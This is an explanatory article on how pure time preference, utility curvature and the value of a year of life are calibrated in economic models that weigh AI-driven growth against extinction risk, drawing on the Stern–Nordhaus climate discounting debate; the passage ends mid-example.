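# Descriptive and prescriptive choices of discount parameters in economic models of AI catastrophe

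## What do the discount parameters do in a model of AI growth and extinction?

Discount parameters determine how much a future benefit counts relative to a present one in an economic model. One of the two most important is pure time preference (ρ), the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. The other is utility curvature (γ, or η, θ or σ in some papers), which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people grow richer.

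Economists disagree about how to set these two parameters. Those who calibrate descriptively choose values that make the model reproduce observed interest rates, saving or risk-taking, while those who calibrate prescriptively rely on ethical arguments about how welfare at different times and levels of wealth should count. The dispute is best known from climate economics. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves attributes almost all of the disagreement between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over cutting emissions to the difference between Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5%. The same parameters now also appear in growth-versus-extinction models, which compare the consumption gains of advanced AI with a probability that it ends humanity.

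### The decision

The standard version comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that without the AI, consumption per person grows at 2% a year, roughly the American rate of the past 150 years. With the AI it grows at 10%. Deploying the AI also carries a one-time probability, δ, that every human dies at once. A social planner, meaning an imagined decision-maker who wants the highest expected welfare, must either deploy it or do without. (The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).)

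The 10% growth rate is an assumption, which Jones chose to be generous about AI's usefulness. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values from 5% to 40%, compared with 1.75% without the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that much of this literature also assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. The simple models leave out the possibility that, if some dangerous technology already exists, faster progress may lower the danger by bringing protective technology sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for safety.

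In words, expected welfare is the probability that humanity survives, times the sum of everyone's utility over all future years, with each year weighted by its distance from today. In symbols:

W = (1 − δ) × ∫ N₀ e^(−Rt) u(cₜ) dt

The integral runs from today to infinity. N₀ is today's population, cₜ is consumption per person t years from now, and u converts consumption into utility, the model's measure of how well a person's life goes in that year. The rate R sets the weights on future years. Utility is zero after humanity dies out, so the formula needs no second term for extinction.

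### The weight on future years

Welfare a hundred years from now counts 22% as much as the same welfare today if ρ is 1.5%, and 61% as much if ρ is 0.5%.

Population growth has the opposite effect. If the population grows at a rate n and the planner adds up everybody's welfare, later years count for more because they hold more people. Combining the two effects gives the effective discount rate, R = ρ − n. Groth (2015), in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics*, makes the same distinction, calling ρ the pure rate of time preference and ρ − n the effective one. With ρ at 1.5% and population growth of 0.5%, R is 1%. A planner who cares only about the average person's welfare would ignore n, so R would equal ρ. Growiec and Prettner set out both versions. Jones adds up everybody's welfare and splits n into births minus deaths; his baseline numbers give R = 2%.

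If utility stays constant at today's level, the whole future is worth 1/R years of present welfare, which is 50 years at R = 2% and 200 years at R = 0.5%. If R falls to zero, this value becomes infinite and the comparison between deploying and not deploying no longer works. A planner with ρ = 0 who counts a population that grows forever faces this problem.

The extinction hazard, h, which is the yearly probability of extinction given survival so far, also affects the weights. Hazards add up over time, but the probability of catastrophe grows more slowly than their sum because the catastrophe can happen only once. In an example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The gap becomes large over long periods. A hazard of 1% a year adds up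 to 1 over a century but gives a 63% chance of extinction.

With a constant hazard h, the chance that anyone is alive t years from now is e^(−ht). Expected welfare in that year is therefore weighted by e^(−(R+h)t), so h has the same effect as an equal increase in R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) identifies the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick as a forerunner of this idea. He held that the date of a person's happiness cannot affect its value, but made an exception for doubt about whether later people will exist. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), individual mortality and extinction risk are the only reasons for discounting, and they are enough to produce the exponential weights that economists normally use.

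R and h enter the sum in the same way but have different justifications. The pure time preference in R is either a judgement about what matters or a description of how impatient people are, whereas the hazard h is a claim about how dangerous the world is. The hazard also differs from the one-time probability δ, which is outside the integral because Jones assumes the AI's risk is resolved at the moment of deployment. In the simple deploy-or-not model, h is zero.

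### Utility, its ceiling and its zero point

Jones uses a utility function that is common in macroeconomics, with one addition:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

The constant ū is added to the utility function. Without it, the function depends only on its curvature, γ. An extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ), so doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of the next dollar by half at γ = 1 and by three quarters at γ = 2.

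The formula needs the constant ū because the model compares being alive with being dead. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero, which by itself is a harmless choice of scale. But for γ above 1, the second term of the formula is negative at every level of consumption. If ū were zero, any life, however comfortable, would rank below death, and extinction would count as an improvement. A constant added to everyone's utility cancels in ordinary discounting problems, where the same people exist whichever option the planner picks, but not when one option may leave nobody alive.

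The table shows the function at three levels of consumption, with today's American average set to 1. In both columns, ū is chosen so that today's utility is 6, and the next part explains why.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Log utility (γ = 1): 6 + ln c | γ = 2: 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 6.999 |

At 10% growth, consumption reaches ten times today's level in about 23 years and a thousand times in about 69. Under log utility, growth from ten times to a thousand times today's level adds twice as much utility as the first tenfold increase, and utility keeps rising without limit. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7 units, and a person today already has 6. The first tenfold increase adds nine tenths of the remaining unit, and all later growth can add only the last tenth. Utility is bounded in this way for every γ above 1; at γ = 3 the ceiling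 is 6.5 units. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey used such a ceiling, which he called Bliss, in the 1928 paper that founded this branch of economics.

Values of γ below 1 are possible but awkward, because utility then rises so fast with consumption that its sum over future years can be infinite even when R is positive. At γ = 0.7 and 10% growth, the sum is finite only if R exceeds 3%. Jones concentrates on γ of 1 and above, while the lowest value Growiec and Prettner use is 0.7.

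Growiec and Prettner also set the zero point of utility differently. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to stay alive and set utility to zero at that minimum, so a life at bare subsistence is worth no more than death, and any consumption above it is a gain. With γ = 2, their utility ceiling is 1 rather than Jones's 7, but only because the units differ. The important quantity is how far people today are from the ceiling, which in their version depends on today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence.

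### The value of a year of life

Faster growth pays off in consumption. Extinction costs years of life. To set one against the other the model needs an exchange rate between them, and that is the value of a year of life:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator is the utility a person loses by losing a year of life. Dividing by u′, the utility of one more unit of consumption, converts this loss into units of consumption. Dividing by c then expresses it in years' worth of consumption.

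For the United States, Jones puts v at about 6. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people require or pay for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 per remaining year. Dividing that by average annual consumption of about $40,000 gives a little over 6. A person with v = 6 would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year.

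Once γ is chosen, this measurement also determines ū. For v to equal 6 at today's consumption, ū must be 6 with log utility and 7 with γ = 2. Changing γ therefore requires changing ū too, or the model will no longer match what people pay to stay alive.

As consumption grows, v rises, and it rises faster when utility has higher curvature. At ten times today's consumption, v is 8.3 under log utility but 69 with γ = 2, because extra consumption is then nearly worthless while a year of life is still valuable. A rich society with high curvature therefore has little to gain from more growth and much to lose from extinction.

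### The Ramsey rule

Interest rates enter the model through the Ramsey rule, which describes a planner or household that has no reason to save more or less than it does. Suppose such a household gives up one unit of consumption today and invests it at the interest rate r.

1. Today it loses the value of one unit of consumption.
2. Next year it receives 1 + r units.
3. Next year's welfare counts for less by the fraction ρ, because it comes later.
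4. Each unit is also worth less next year, because the household will be richer. If consumption grows at the rate g, the value of a unit falls by about γ × g.

For the trade to leave the household neither better nor worse off, the interest has to make up for both reductions:

r = ρ + γg

With ρ = 1.5%, γ = 2 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. Of this, 4 points come from curvature and growth and 1.5 from impatience.

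Someone who calibrates descriptively observes r and g, then looks for a ρ and a γ that fit the rule. But one equation cannot determine two unknowns. A pure time preference of 3.5% with log utility gives the same 5.5%, so interest rates alone do not show whether utility has a ceiling. They do not reveal ū either, since adding a constant to utility leaves the rule unchanged. The value people place on their own survival has to come from other evidence, such as the wages they demand for dangerous work.

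The rule is also easy to misapply. Its 5.5% rate is for discounting small amounts of consumption and, as Greaves explains, suits marginal projects, which leave the path of the economy roughly unchanged. Extinction eliminates all future welfare, and these models discount that loss at the lower rate R. With a constant population and ρ = 1.5%, welfare a century from now gets 22% of the weight of welfare today, compared with less than 0.5% at a rate of 5.5%.

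### The risk cutoff

The planner deploys the AI if expected welfare with it, (1 − δ) times the discounted sum under fast growth, exceeds the discounted sum under ordinary growth. The probability that makes the two equal is the risk cutoff:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives)

The cutoff δ* is the largest one-time extinction probability at which deployment is still worthwhile. To decide whether to deploy, the planner has to compare δ* with a separate estimate of the extinction risk from AI.

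In the Ramsey example, ρ = 1.5% and γ = 2. If the population is constant, R = ρ, and the discounted sum of utility per person is 7/R − 1/(R + g). This sum is 438 at 2% growth and 458 at 10% growth. Growing five times as fast raises the value of the future by less than 5%, because people today are already close to the ceiling on utility. The cutoff is 1 − 438/458, or about 4.3%. Log utility with ρ = 3.5%, the other pair of parameters that fits a 5.5% interest rate, gives a cutoff of about 26%.

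Curvature accounts for most of that gap. In these calculations, the same parameter, γ, sets how much people want to smooth consumption over time, how averse they are to risk, and how much a planner minds inequality between poorer and richer generations. Growiec and Prettner caution that a person's wish for steady consumption may be a poor measure of humanity's willingness to accept existential risk.

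## What did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about?

Stern and Nordhaus drew on two traditions that had conflicted for decades. Ramsey took the prescriptive approach, before it had that name, in his 1928 paper on how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones, so his ρ was zero. He called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. He did not deny that people are impatient, but he thought their impatience was a poor guide to what a nation should do.

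### Where the labels come from

The words "descriptive" and "prescriptive" entered the debate in 1996, in a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) credit the distinction to Kenneth Arrow, William Cline, Karl-Göran Mäler, Mohan Munasinghe, Ray Squitieri and Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote the report's chapter on discounting. The IPCC (2007) summed it up as the difference between the discount rates people should apply (prescriptive) and the rates savers and investors actually apply (descriptive).

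The six lead authors did not settle the matter among themselves. Arrow wrote afterwards that his discussions with the others had been very clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement".

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for the same report covers both approaches without using the labels. The first uses the right-hand side of the Ramsey rule and tends to give a discount rate between 0.5% and 3%. The second starts from the returns on long-term, risk-free public investments, which the IPCC put at 3% to 6% after inflation. Supporters of using market returns argue that a government could invest at those rates instead of cutting emissions, then spend the proceeds on future generations. A climate policy with a lower return would leave those generations worse off than the investment would.

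The IPCC illustrated how much the discount rate matters with an example of $1,000 of damage occurring a hundred years from now. Avoiding that damage is worth $370 today at a discount rate of 1% and $7.60 at 5%.

The prescriptive and descriptive approaches are methods of choosing a discount rate, and either can produce a range of rates. In its next assessment, the IPCC associated the prescriptive approach with rates of around 2 to 3% (the online text has "2%–33%", apparently a misprint) and the descriptive approach with rates of at least 6%.

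### Stern's parameters

The dispute became widely known in 2006, when Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, published a review of climate economics for the British government. Stern concluded that strong and early action would cost about 1% of world output a year. He estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent loss of at least 5% of consumption. Since most of the harm lies far in the future, the comparison depends heavily on the weight given to future harm.

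Stern set pure time preference at 0.1% a year. Like Ramsey, he saw no ethical reason to give people less weight because they are born later, and the whole 0.1% represents the chance of human extinction. In the AI models, this is an extinction hazard, h, and Stern's pure time preference in the strict sense is zero. A hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. Using Stern's 0.1% in a model that already includes an extinction probability could count the same risk twice.

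Stern chose γ = 1, or log utility, for utility curvature. He could cite empirical estimates close to that value, and it also has a simple ethical meaning, which is that losing 1% of consumption is equally bad for a rich person and a poor one. Higher curvature would put more weight on the poor, but in a growing economy it would also put less on future people, because they will be richer.

The third number, growth in consumption per person of about 1.3% a year, is a forecast. It was the average over roughly two centuries in the Review's baseline. The Ramsey rule then gives

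r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

Nearly all of this rate comes from the expectation that later generations will be richer.

### Nordhaus's parameters

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, had been building models of the climate and the economy since the 1970s. His best known is DICE, which calculates saving, investment, emissions, warming and damage together. In 2007 he published a response to Stern in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, using ρ = 1.5% and γ = 2. With consumption growing at about 2% a year, these give a discount rate of 5.5%, as in the earlier Ramsey example. The rate falls in later decades as growth slows, so any single figure, such as Greaves's 5% for Nordhaus, depends on the period it averages over.

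Nordhaus chose ρ and γ jointly so that the return on capital in his model would match the returns he observed in markets. He would have accepted a different ρ if γ had changed to compensate. He did not defend his ρ of 1.5% as the morally right rate for discounting the welfare of people born next year.

Nordhaus had two reasons for matching DICE's parameters to market returns. First, DICE has to predict how an economy behaves before it can be used to evaluate climate policy, and with Stern's parameters the people in the model would save far more than real people do. Second, matching market returns let him compare emissions cuts with alternative investments, as the IPCC had described. A hundred dollars invested at 5.5% grows to about $21,000 in a century, compared with about $400 at 1.4%. If both investments are available, and someone actually makes the 5.5% investment and passes on the proceeds,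 cutting emissions for a 1.4% return is a poor way to help people in the next century.

Nordhaus also objected to the authority that Stern seemed to claim with his method. He accused the Review of adopting the viewpoint of a world social planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". He thought analysts advising governments should use the trade-offs their citizens actually make. Stern answered that markets mostly reflect how people provide for themselves over their own lifetimes. He argued that people who will live in 2150 have no part in today's markets, so interest rates cannot show what the living owe them.

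With Stern's 1.4%, avoiding $1,000 of damage in a century is worth about $250 today. With Nordhaus's 5.5% it is worth less than $5.

### Stern's discounting in Nordhaus's model

Stern and Nordhaus also used different climate models and damage estimates, so the gap between their recommendations might have had causes other than discounting. Nordhaus tested this by putting Stern's ρ and γ into DICE without changing its climate equations, damage estimates or costs of cutting emissions.

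Nordhaus compared the carbon prices that his DICE model calculated for 2015. A carbon price in DICE is the tax on emissions that gives the highest welfare, and a higher price means deeper cuts in emissions.

| Discounting used in DICE | ρ | γ | Carbon price in 2015, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own | 1.5% | 2 | $35 |
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | $360 |
| Stern's ρ, with γ raised to match market returns | 0.1% | about 3 | $36 |

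Replacing Nordhaus's two discount parameters with Stern's raised the carbon price in Nordhaus's model tenfold, from about $10 to about $98 per ton of carbon dioxide. The higher price is close to Stern's own estimate of $85 for the damage from an extra ton.

The experiment shows that changing ρ and γ alone, with the climate science held fixed, is enough to produce a gap as large as the one between Stern and Nordhaus. It does not prove that the rest of the Stern Review was irrelevant. Stern's team used a model with a wider spread of possible damages, and they maintained that their treatment of risk had also raised the estimate.

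The last row of the table keeps Stern's near-zero ρ, but the carbon price returns to Nordhaus's level. Treating generations equally raises the price only if γ is also low. When γ is high, later generations still lose most of their weight because they will be richer.

### Many pairs fit one interest rate

Nordhaus could restore the $36 price because market returns determine only the sum ρ + γg. With growth of 2%, any pair of values satisfying ρ = 5.5% − 2% × γ reproduces his interest rate. The next table gives four such pairs. The third column shows the weight on welfare a century from now, relative to the same welfare today. The last column shows the ceiling on utility under Jones's calibration, in which a person today has 6 units.

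| ρ | γ | Weight on welfare in 100 years | Utility ceiling (today = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 90% | 6.6 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 22% | 7 |
| 2.5% | 1.5 | 8% | 8 |
| 3.5% | 1 | 3% | none |

An economist who expects 2% growth to continue can use any of the four rows to value small amounts of future consumption and get the same result. If growth changes, the rows imply different interest rates. At 1% growth, for example, the top row would imply a rate of 2.8% and the bottom row 4.5%.

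They differ much more when the loss is extinction, because then the weight on future welfare and the ceiling matter separately. The second and fourth rows are the pairs behind the earlier risk cutoffs of about 4.3% and 26%. Descriptive calibration to an interest rate therefore can't settle the AI decision without further evidence for choosing one row, such as data on how much risk people take.

Prescriptive reasoning can also support more than one row. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta agreed with Stern that ρ should be close to zero but objected to γ = 1 on purely ethical grounds, because he thought it showed too little concern for inequality between rich and poor. He favoured values of 2 or more. Putting γ = 3 into Stern's formula, with growth still at 1.3%, gives a discount rate of 4%, which is closer to Nordhaus's rate than to Stern's.

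The two labels also obscure differences of purpose. In *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, Kelleher distinguishes five approaches to the social discount rate, the rate for judging public policies. He criticises two and argues that the other three are to some degree compatible. One reason they can be compatible, as Nordhaus's case shows, is that predicting what savers will do is a factual question, while ranking policies is a question about what to do. An economist could consistently use market returns for the prediction and an ethical ρ for the ranking. DICE and most models of its kind use one pair of parameters for both.

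### How each side moved

Nordhaus kept ρ at 1.5% in the 2016 version of DICE but lowered γ from 2 to 1.45. The average return on capital in the model over the rest of the century fell to about 4.25%. He was still choosing the two values together to fit the returns he thought realistic. In the 2023 version, which he wrote with Lint Barrage, the discount rate also includes an adjustment for the riskiness of investments in climate policy.

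Stern's later work relied less on a low discount rate. In 2015 he and Simon Dietz changed three other assumptions in DICE. They let warming slow economic growth, let damages rise more steeply at high temperatures, and allowed for the chance that the climate responds more strongly than expected. With these changes, they found a case for deep emission cuts without lowering Nordhaus's pure time preference. Nordhaus's experiment had shown that discounting was enough to explain the gap in 2007, but changing these other assumptions can also lead to Stern's conclusion.

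As interest rates fell, descriptive calibration began to produce discount rates low enough that they would once have looked prescriptive. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency set its central discount rate at about 2% to match government bond yields. Its parameters were ρ = 0.2% and γ = 1.24. Both are much closer to Stern's values than to those Nordhaus used in 2007, although the agency followed Nordhaus's general method of fitting a market rate.

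### What experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts on discounting, asking for a risk-free social discount rate and, separately, for their views on its components. The median recommendation was 2%, which more than three quarters of the experts found acceptable. An earlier working paper on the survey (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) reported recommendations ranging from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%. Still, over 90% of the experts accepted some rate between 1% and 3%.

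Stern's 1.4% is inside that band and Nordhaus's 5.5% is well above it. The comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus, because the survey concerned a risk-free rate and he matched his rate to the return on capital, which includes a reward for bearing risk.

For an AI model, the separate parameters matter more than the overall rate. The most common answer for ρ was zero, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). A minority of high values pulls the mean above the median, and Nordhaus's 1.5% is above both. The median answer for γ was 1. The typical expert was therefore near Stern on both parameters, though more willing to discount for time alone.

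Modellers cannot work backwards from the 2% rate to values of ρ and γ for use elsewhere. Drupp and colleagues found that most experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, when they recommended a rate, and many wanted official guidance to account for uncertainty, changing relative prices and other ethical approaches. An expert might combine a ρ of zero with a 2% discount rate for reasons that the rule leaves out.

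Most of the experts thought that both ethical considerations and observed behaviour should play a part in setting the discount rate, but on average they wanted ethical considerations to count for more.

Frikk Nesje, Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom extended the comparison to philosophers in a 2023 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. They found that economists and philosophers broadly agreed on climate policy paths but gave different reasons, even though the many philosophers who share Ramsey's view of pure time preference might have led them to expect a wide gap. This agreement is reassuring for climate policy, where several combinations of ρ and γ can lead to the same path, but it is less helpful for extinction, where those combinations lead to different decisions.

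## Which approach do the published AI models take?

Most of the AI models mix the two approaches. An author may base one parameter on evidence about behaviour, another on ordinary practice among economists, and a third on a judgement about which conclusions are acceptable. Going through the papers parameter by parameter is therefore more useful than assigning each paper to one approach.

Five papers give enough numbers to tell which approach they take. Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk is tolerable in exchange for growth. In a follow-up, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, tries to explain why AI stocks are so expensive. Gan studies whether a regulator can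 limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development.

| Paper | ρ, per year | γ | How survival is valued | Stated reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | 1% after subtracting the birth rate; −0.45% in a variant | 1, 2 and 3 | A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, from the value of a statistical life | γ: common practice, and what γ ≤ 1 would imply; ρ: none | Mixed |
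| Jones, spending paper | 1% | 2 | $10 million per life, from US government agencies | Convention | Descriptive for survival, convention for the rest |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5% | 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2 | Utility is zero at bare subsistence | γ: estimates of individual risk aversion; ρ: a historically realistic range | Mixed, with a grid of values |
| Chen | About 4% | 4 | Stocks pay nothing after extinction | None | Descriptive in purpose |
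| Gan | 3%, on AI services only | 0.5, on AI services only | Kept separate from the value of services | γ: customers prefer steady service; ρ: none | No choice needed for the risk limit |

Jones, Chen, and Growiec and Prettner do not present these values as a choice between descriptive and prescriptive calibration. Growiec and Prettner come closest by calling their exercise normative, but they defend their preferred γ with estimates of how individuals behave.

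### The mixture in *The A.I. Dilemma*

Jones has the strongest behavioural evidence for the value of survival, which he calibrates descriptively from the value of a statistical life. He has no such evidence for pure time preference. In the model that produces the risk cutoffs, he assumes without giving a reason that ρ minus the birth rate is 1%. ρ itself would be 2% if births just replaced deaths, which Jones sets at 1% of the population a year, and 2.5% if there were enough births for the population to grow by 0.5% a year. Both combinations give the same effective discount rate, R = 2%, so the model doesn't need to separate them. But comparing Jones's 1% directly with Nordhaus's 1.5% makes Jones seem the more patient of the two, when with a constant population his ρ is 2% and he is the less patient.

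Jones also sets ρ minus the birth rate at a lower value, −0.45%, to show what happens when the future gets more weight. In one of his scenarios, AI halves the death rate to 0.5%, which leaves an effective discount rate of 0.05%. Anything much lower would make the value of the future infinite. With births at 1%, this variant implies a ρ of 0.55%, which is close to the median in Drupp and colleagues' survey of experts, but Jones chose it for this mathematical reason and does not justify it by the ethics of discounting.

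His simpler opening model needs no value for ρ at all. There, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and consumption then stays constant for as long as humanity survives. Using the AI for one more period raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of ending the world. The gain and the loss would both last forever, so ρ scales them equally and cancels out. The planner continues as long as

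δ × v ≤ g

If v (the value of a year of life) is 6 and g is 10%, the planner stops immediately when the risk per period exceeds about 1.7%. The discount rate matters only when growth takes time, because extinction then destroys welfare from today onwards, while most of the benefits of growth come later.

### An ethical test for a descriptive parameter

Jones concentrates on γ values of 1 and above because a large literature in macroeconomics does so. He then gives a second argument of a different kind.

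When γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so if AI could deliver infinite consumption immediately, the planner would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty. Jones writes that this "strikes me as unappealing" and that his reaction fits the literature's preference for γ above 1.

Nobody has ever chosen between infinite consumption and human extinction, so no wage, interest rate or insurance premium can show what people would choose. Jones rejects a value of γ because of the decision it leads to, which is how prescriptive economists argue. His reasoning is much like Dasgupta's objection that γ = 1 implies too little concern for inequality. A strict descriptivist would have to accept the unappealing conclusion if γ = 1 fits the evidence.

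Testing a parameter by its consequences is reasonable, but Jones does this for only one of his parameters. With ρ at 2%, happiness a century from now counts for about 14% as much as the same happiness today. Many philosophers find that unappealing too. Jones varies ρ to see how the results change, but he does not ask whether any of the values is acceptable.

The test requires utility to have a ceiling, but that ceiling can be further above today's living standards than γ = 2 implies. For example, utility could be logarithmic until people are 100 times richer than today and flat from then on. Using Jones's other baseline numbers, infinite consumption would then justify an extinction risk of at most 34%, so this function would not justify every gamble. Yet it would still justify a 22% risk of extinction in exchange for 10% growth, compared with about 5% at γ = 2. Someone who shares Jones's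 reaction to the infinite case therefore needs a separate reason to prefer γ = 2, such as evidence about how people value moderate gains.

The treatment of survival also involves an ethical choice. Jones notes that the planner in his model regards the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and that their view would justify lower cutoffs. Observed behaviour can be used to put a price on an individual's risk, but it doesn't justify treating the two cases alike.

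### Conventional parameters in the spending model

In the follow-up paper, a representative person divides income between consumption and AI safety for ten years, after which extinction either happens or the risk passes. The preference parameters, which Jones calls conventional, are γ = 2 and a yearly discount factor of 0.99 (a ρ of about 1%).

The value of survival also has an empirical source. The US Environmental Protection Agency and Department of Transportation value a life at around $10 million or more when they judge safety rules. With average consumption of $56,000 a year, Jones values the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old at about 180 years of consumption.

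Using this figure also makes ρ much less important. What people will pay to stay alive already reflects how they discount their later years, so ρ only discounts the value of life over the ten years before the risk materialises. If the $10 million stays fixed, replacing Jones's 1% with Stern's 0.1% raises the benefit of avoiding extinction by less than 10%, and replacing it with Nordhaus's 1.5% lowers the benefit by about 5%. In climate models, such differences in ρ multiplied the carbon price.

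Whether to count future people affects the value at stake in Jones's model much more than any plausible change in ρ would. His baseline gives no weight to anyone born in the future, and he describes the calculation as entirely selfish. He leaves future people out to show that a large safety budget is worthwhile even without them, but he does not claim that they are unimportant. He says that setting their weight raises complicated philosophical issues. When he includes a future population the size of today's, the value at stake triples.

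Jones tests his results with 10 million simulations that vary the extinction risk, the effectiveness of safety spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period. He keeps γ at 2 and the discount factor at 0.99, so the spread of results reflects uncertainty about those four inputs, not the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discounting.

### A normative exercise with observed preferences

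For γ, Growiec and Prettner use four values from 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably cover the reasonable empirical estimates. They prefer values above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, and they use γ = 1.5 when they summarise their results.

Using those estimates to set a planner's γ requires the ethical premise that a planner should be as cautious about risks to humanity's future as a typical person is about risks to income. Growiec and Prettner recognize this difficulty and mention an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to risks that strike everyone together than to equally large individual risks, because the survivors of individual risks can have children. On that argument, studies of individual risk-taking would understate how cautious the planner should be.

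Growiec and Prettner use values of γ at or below 1 partly because a few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the decision, and they think these people have exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. This is a prediction about who will decide, so results with γ ≤ 1 can be read as showing what a small group would accept. On that reading, they don't show what a benevolent planner should accept.

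The grid for ρ runs from 0.2% to 5%, and Growiec and Prettner defend it as realistic and historically justified. It is wide enough to include values that Stern's supporters and Nordhaus's supporters would each recognise. When they summarise, however, they choose 3%, which they call moderate. Together with γ = 1.5 and their 1.75% growth without AI, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of

3% + 1.5 × 1.75% = 5.6%

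This is almost exactly Nordhaus's 5.5%, so the main results of the normative exercise depend on a pair of parameters that a descriptive economist could have chosen in 2007.

Growiec and Prettner also let ρ represent several motives at once, listing short-sightedness, limited rationality, fear of one's own death, fear of human extinction and a concern for fairness between generations in a footnote. Economists can combine all of these when describing behaviour, since they all affect how people save, but have to separate them when prescribing what a planner should do. Ramsey would have rejected short-sightedness, and most people who care about fairness between generations treat that concern as a reason to lower ρ. A single number between 0.2% and 5% cannot show which of these motives the planner is acting on.

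Growiec and Prettner's value of survival has less behavioural support than Jones's, because they do not adjust their utility function, which is zero at bare subsistence, to match what people pay for safety. Their published cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. That is close to an American's yearly consumption in dollars, which suggests a subsistence level of about one dollar a year. With log utility, a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption, nearly double Jones's figure. With γ = 1.5, it is worth more than 400. People who valued their lives that highly would give up far more of their income for small gains in safety than real people do, so the γ in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, though taken from observed behaviour, leads to a value of life that conflicts with it.

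### Models built for other purposes

Chen's aim is descriptive, since the model is meant to explain prices. In it, investors buy AI stocks as partial insurance against a sudden advance in AI that would take away part of their income. Chen uses a discount factor of 0.96 (a ρ of about 4%) and γ = 4, and does not defend either value. By the Ramsey rule, these values imply an interest rate of about 12% before any AI risk is added, so despite the descriptive aim, they do not come from matching ordinary interest rates.

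Chen wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents wrote the rest of the paper. The preface acknowledges that one proposition, about a household that can block AI development, is wrong as stated unless extinction risk is left out. The household's utility function has γ above 1 but no constant ū, so extinction counts as an improvement. The paper calls this assumption conservative because it makes the household less eager to block AI. The assumption matters little for an argument about the fear of losing income, but it makes the utility function unsuitable for deciding how much extinction risk is tolerable.

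Gan largely avoids the problem by never converting risk into money. He can check whether a regulator can keep to both limits, on hazard and on delay, without choosing ρ or a value of life. He discounts only when adding up the value of the AI services that customers lose. There he uses a rate of 3% a year and assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity, which is equivalent to γ = 0.5. Over the five years he considers, a 3% rate reduces the weight on the last services by only about 14%. Whoever sets the maximum hazard still has to answer the ethical question.

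Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same family of utility functions as Jones, but their main results are theorems that don't assign values to ρ and γ. Readers can insert descriptive or prescriptive values and check whether the theorems' conditions hold.

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish use discounting to predict what interest rates would be if investors expected either very fast growth or extinction. This prediction depends on investors' actual preferences, so only descriptive calibration is appropriate.

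The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the most explicit about his ethical assumptions. His 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and considers temporal discounting within that view. Like Jones's selfish baseline, this determines whose welfare counts before ρ is applied, but Jones doesn't name the moral view behind his choice.

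### Discounting and the value of waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a powerful new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the harm over time. According to Jones, the model shows that delaying adoption can be optimal when the harm is partly irreversible.

Discounting matters here because waiting reduces consumption now but may prevent losses later. In a simple example with invented numbers, every unit of consumption is equally valuable, and adopting the technology today rather than next year brings 2 extra units. The technology has a 1% chance of being harmful, and if it is, early adoption would cause a permanent loss of 5 units a year. Waiting one year would reveal whether it is harmful.

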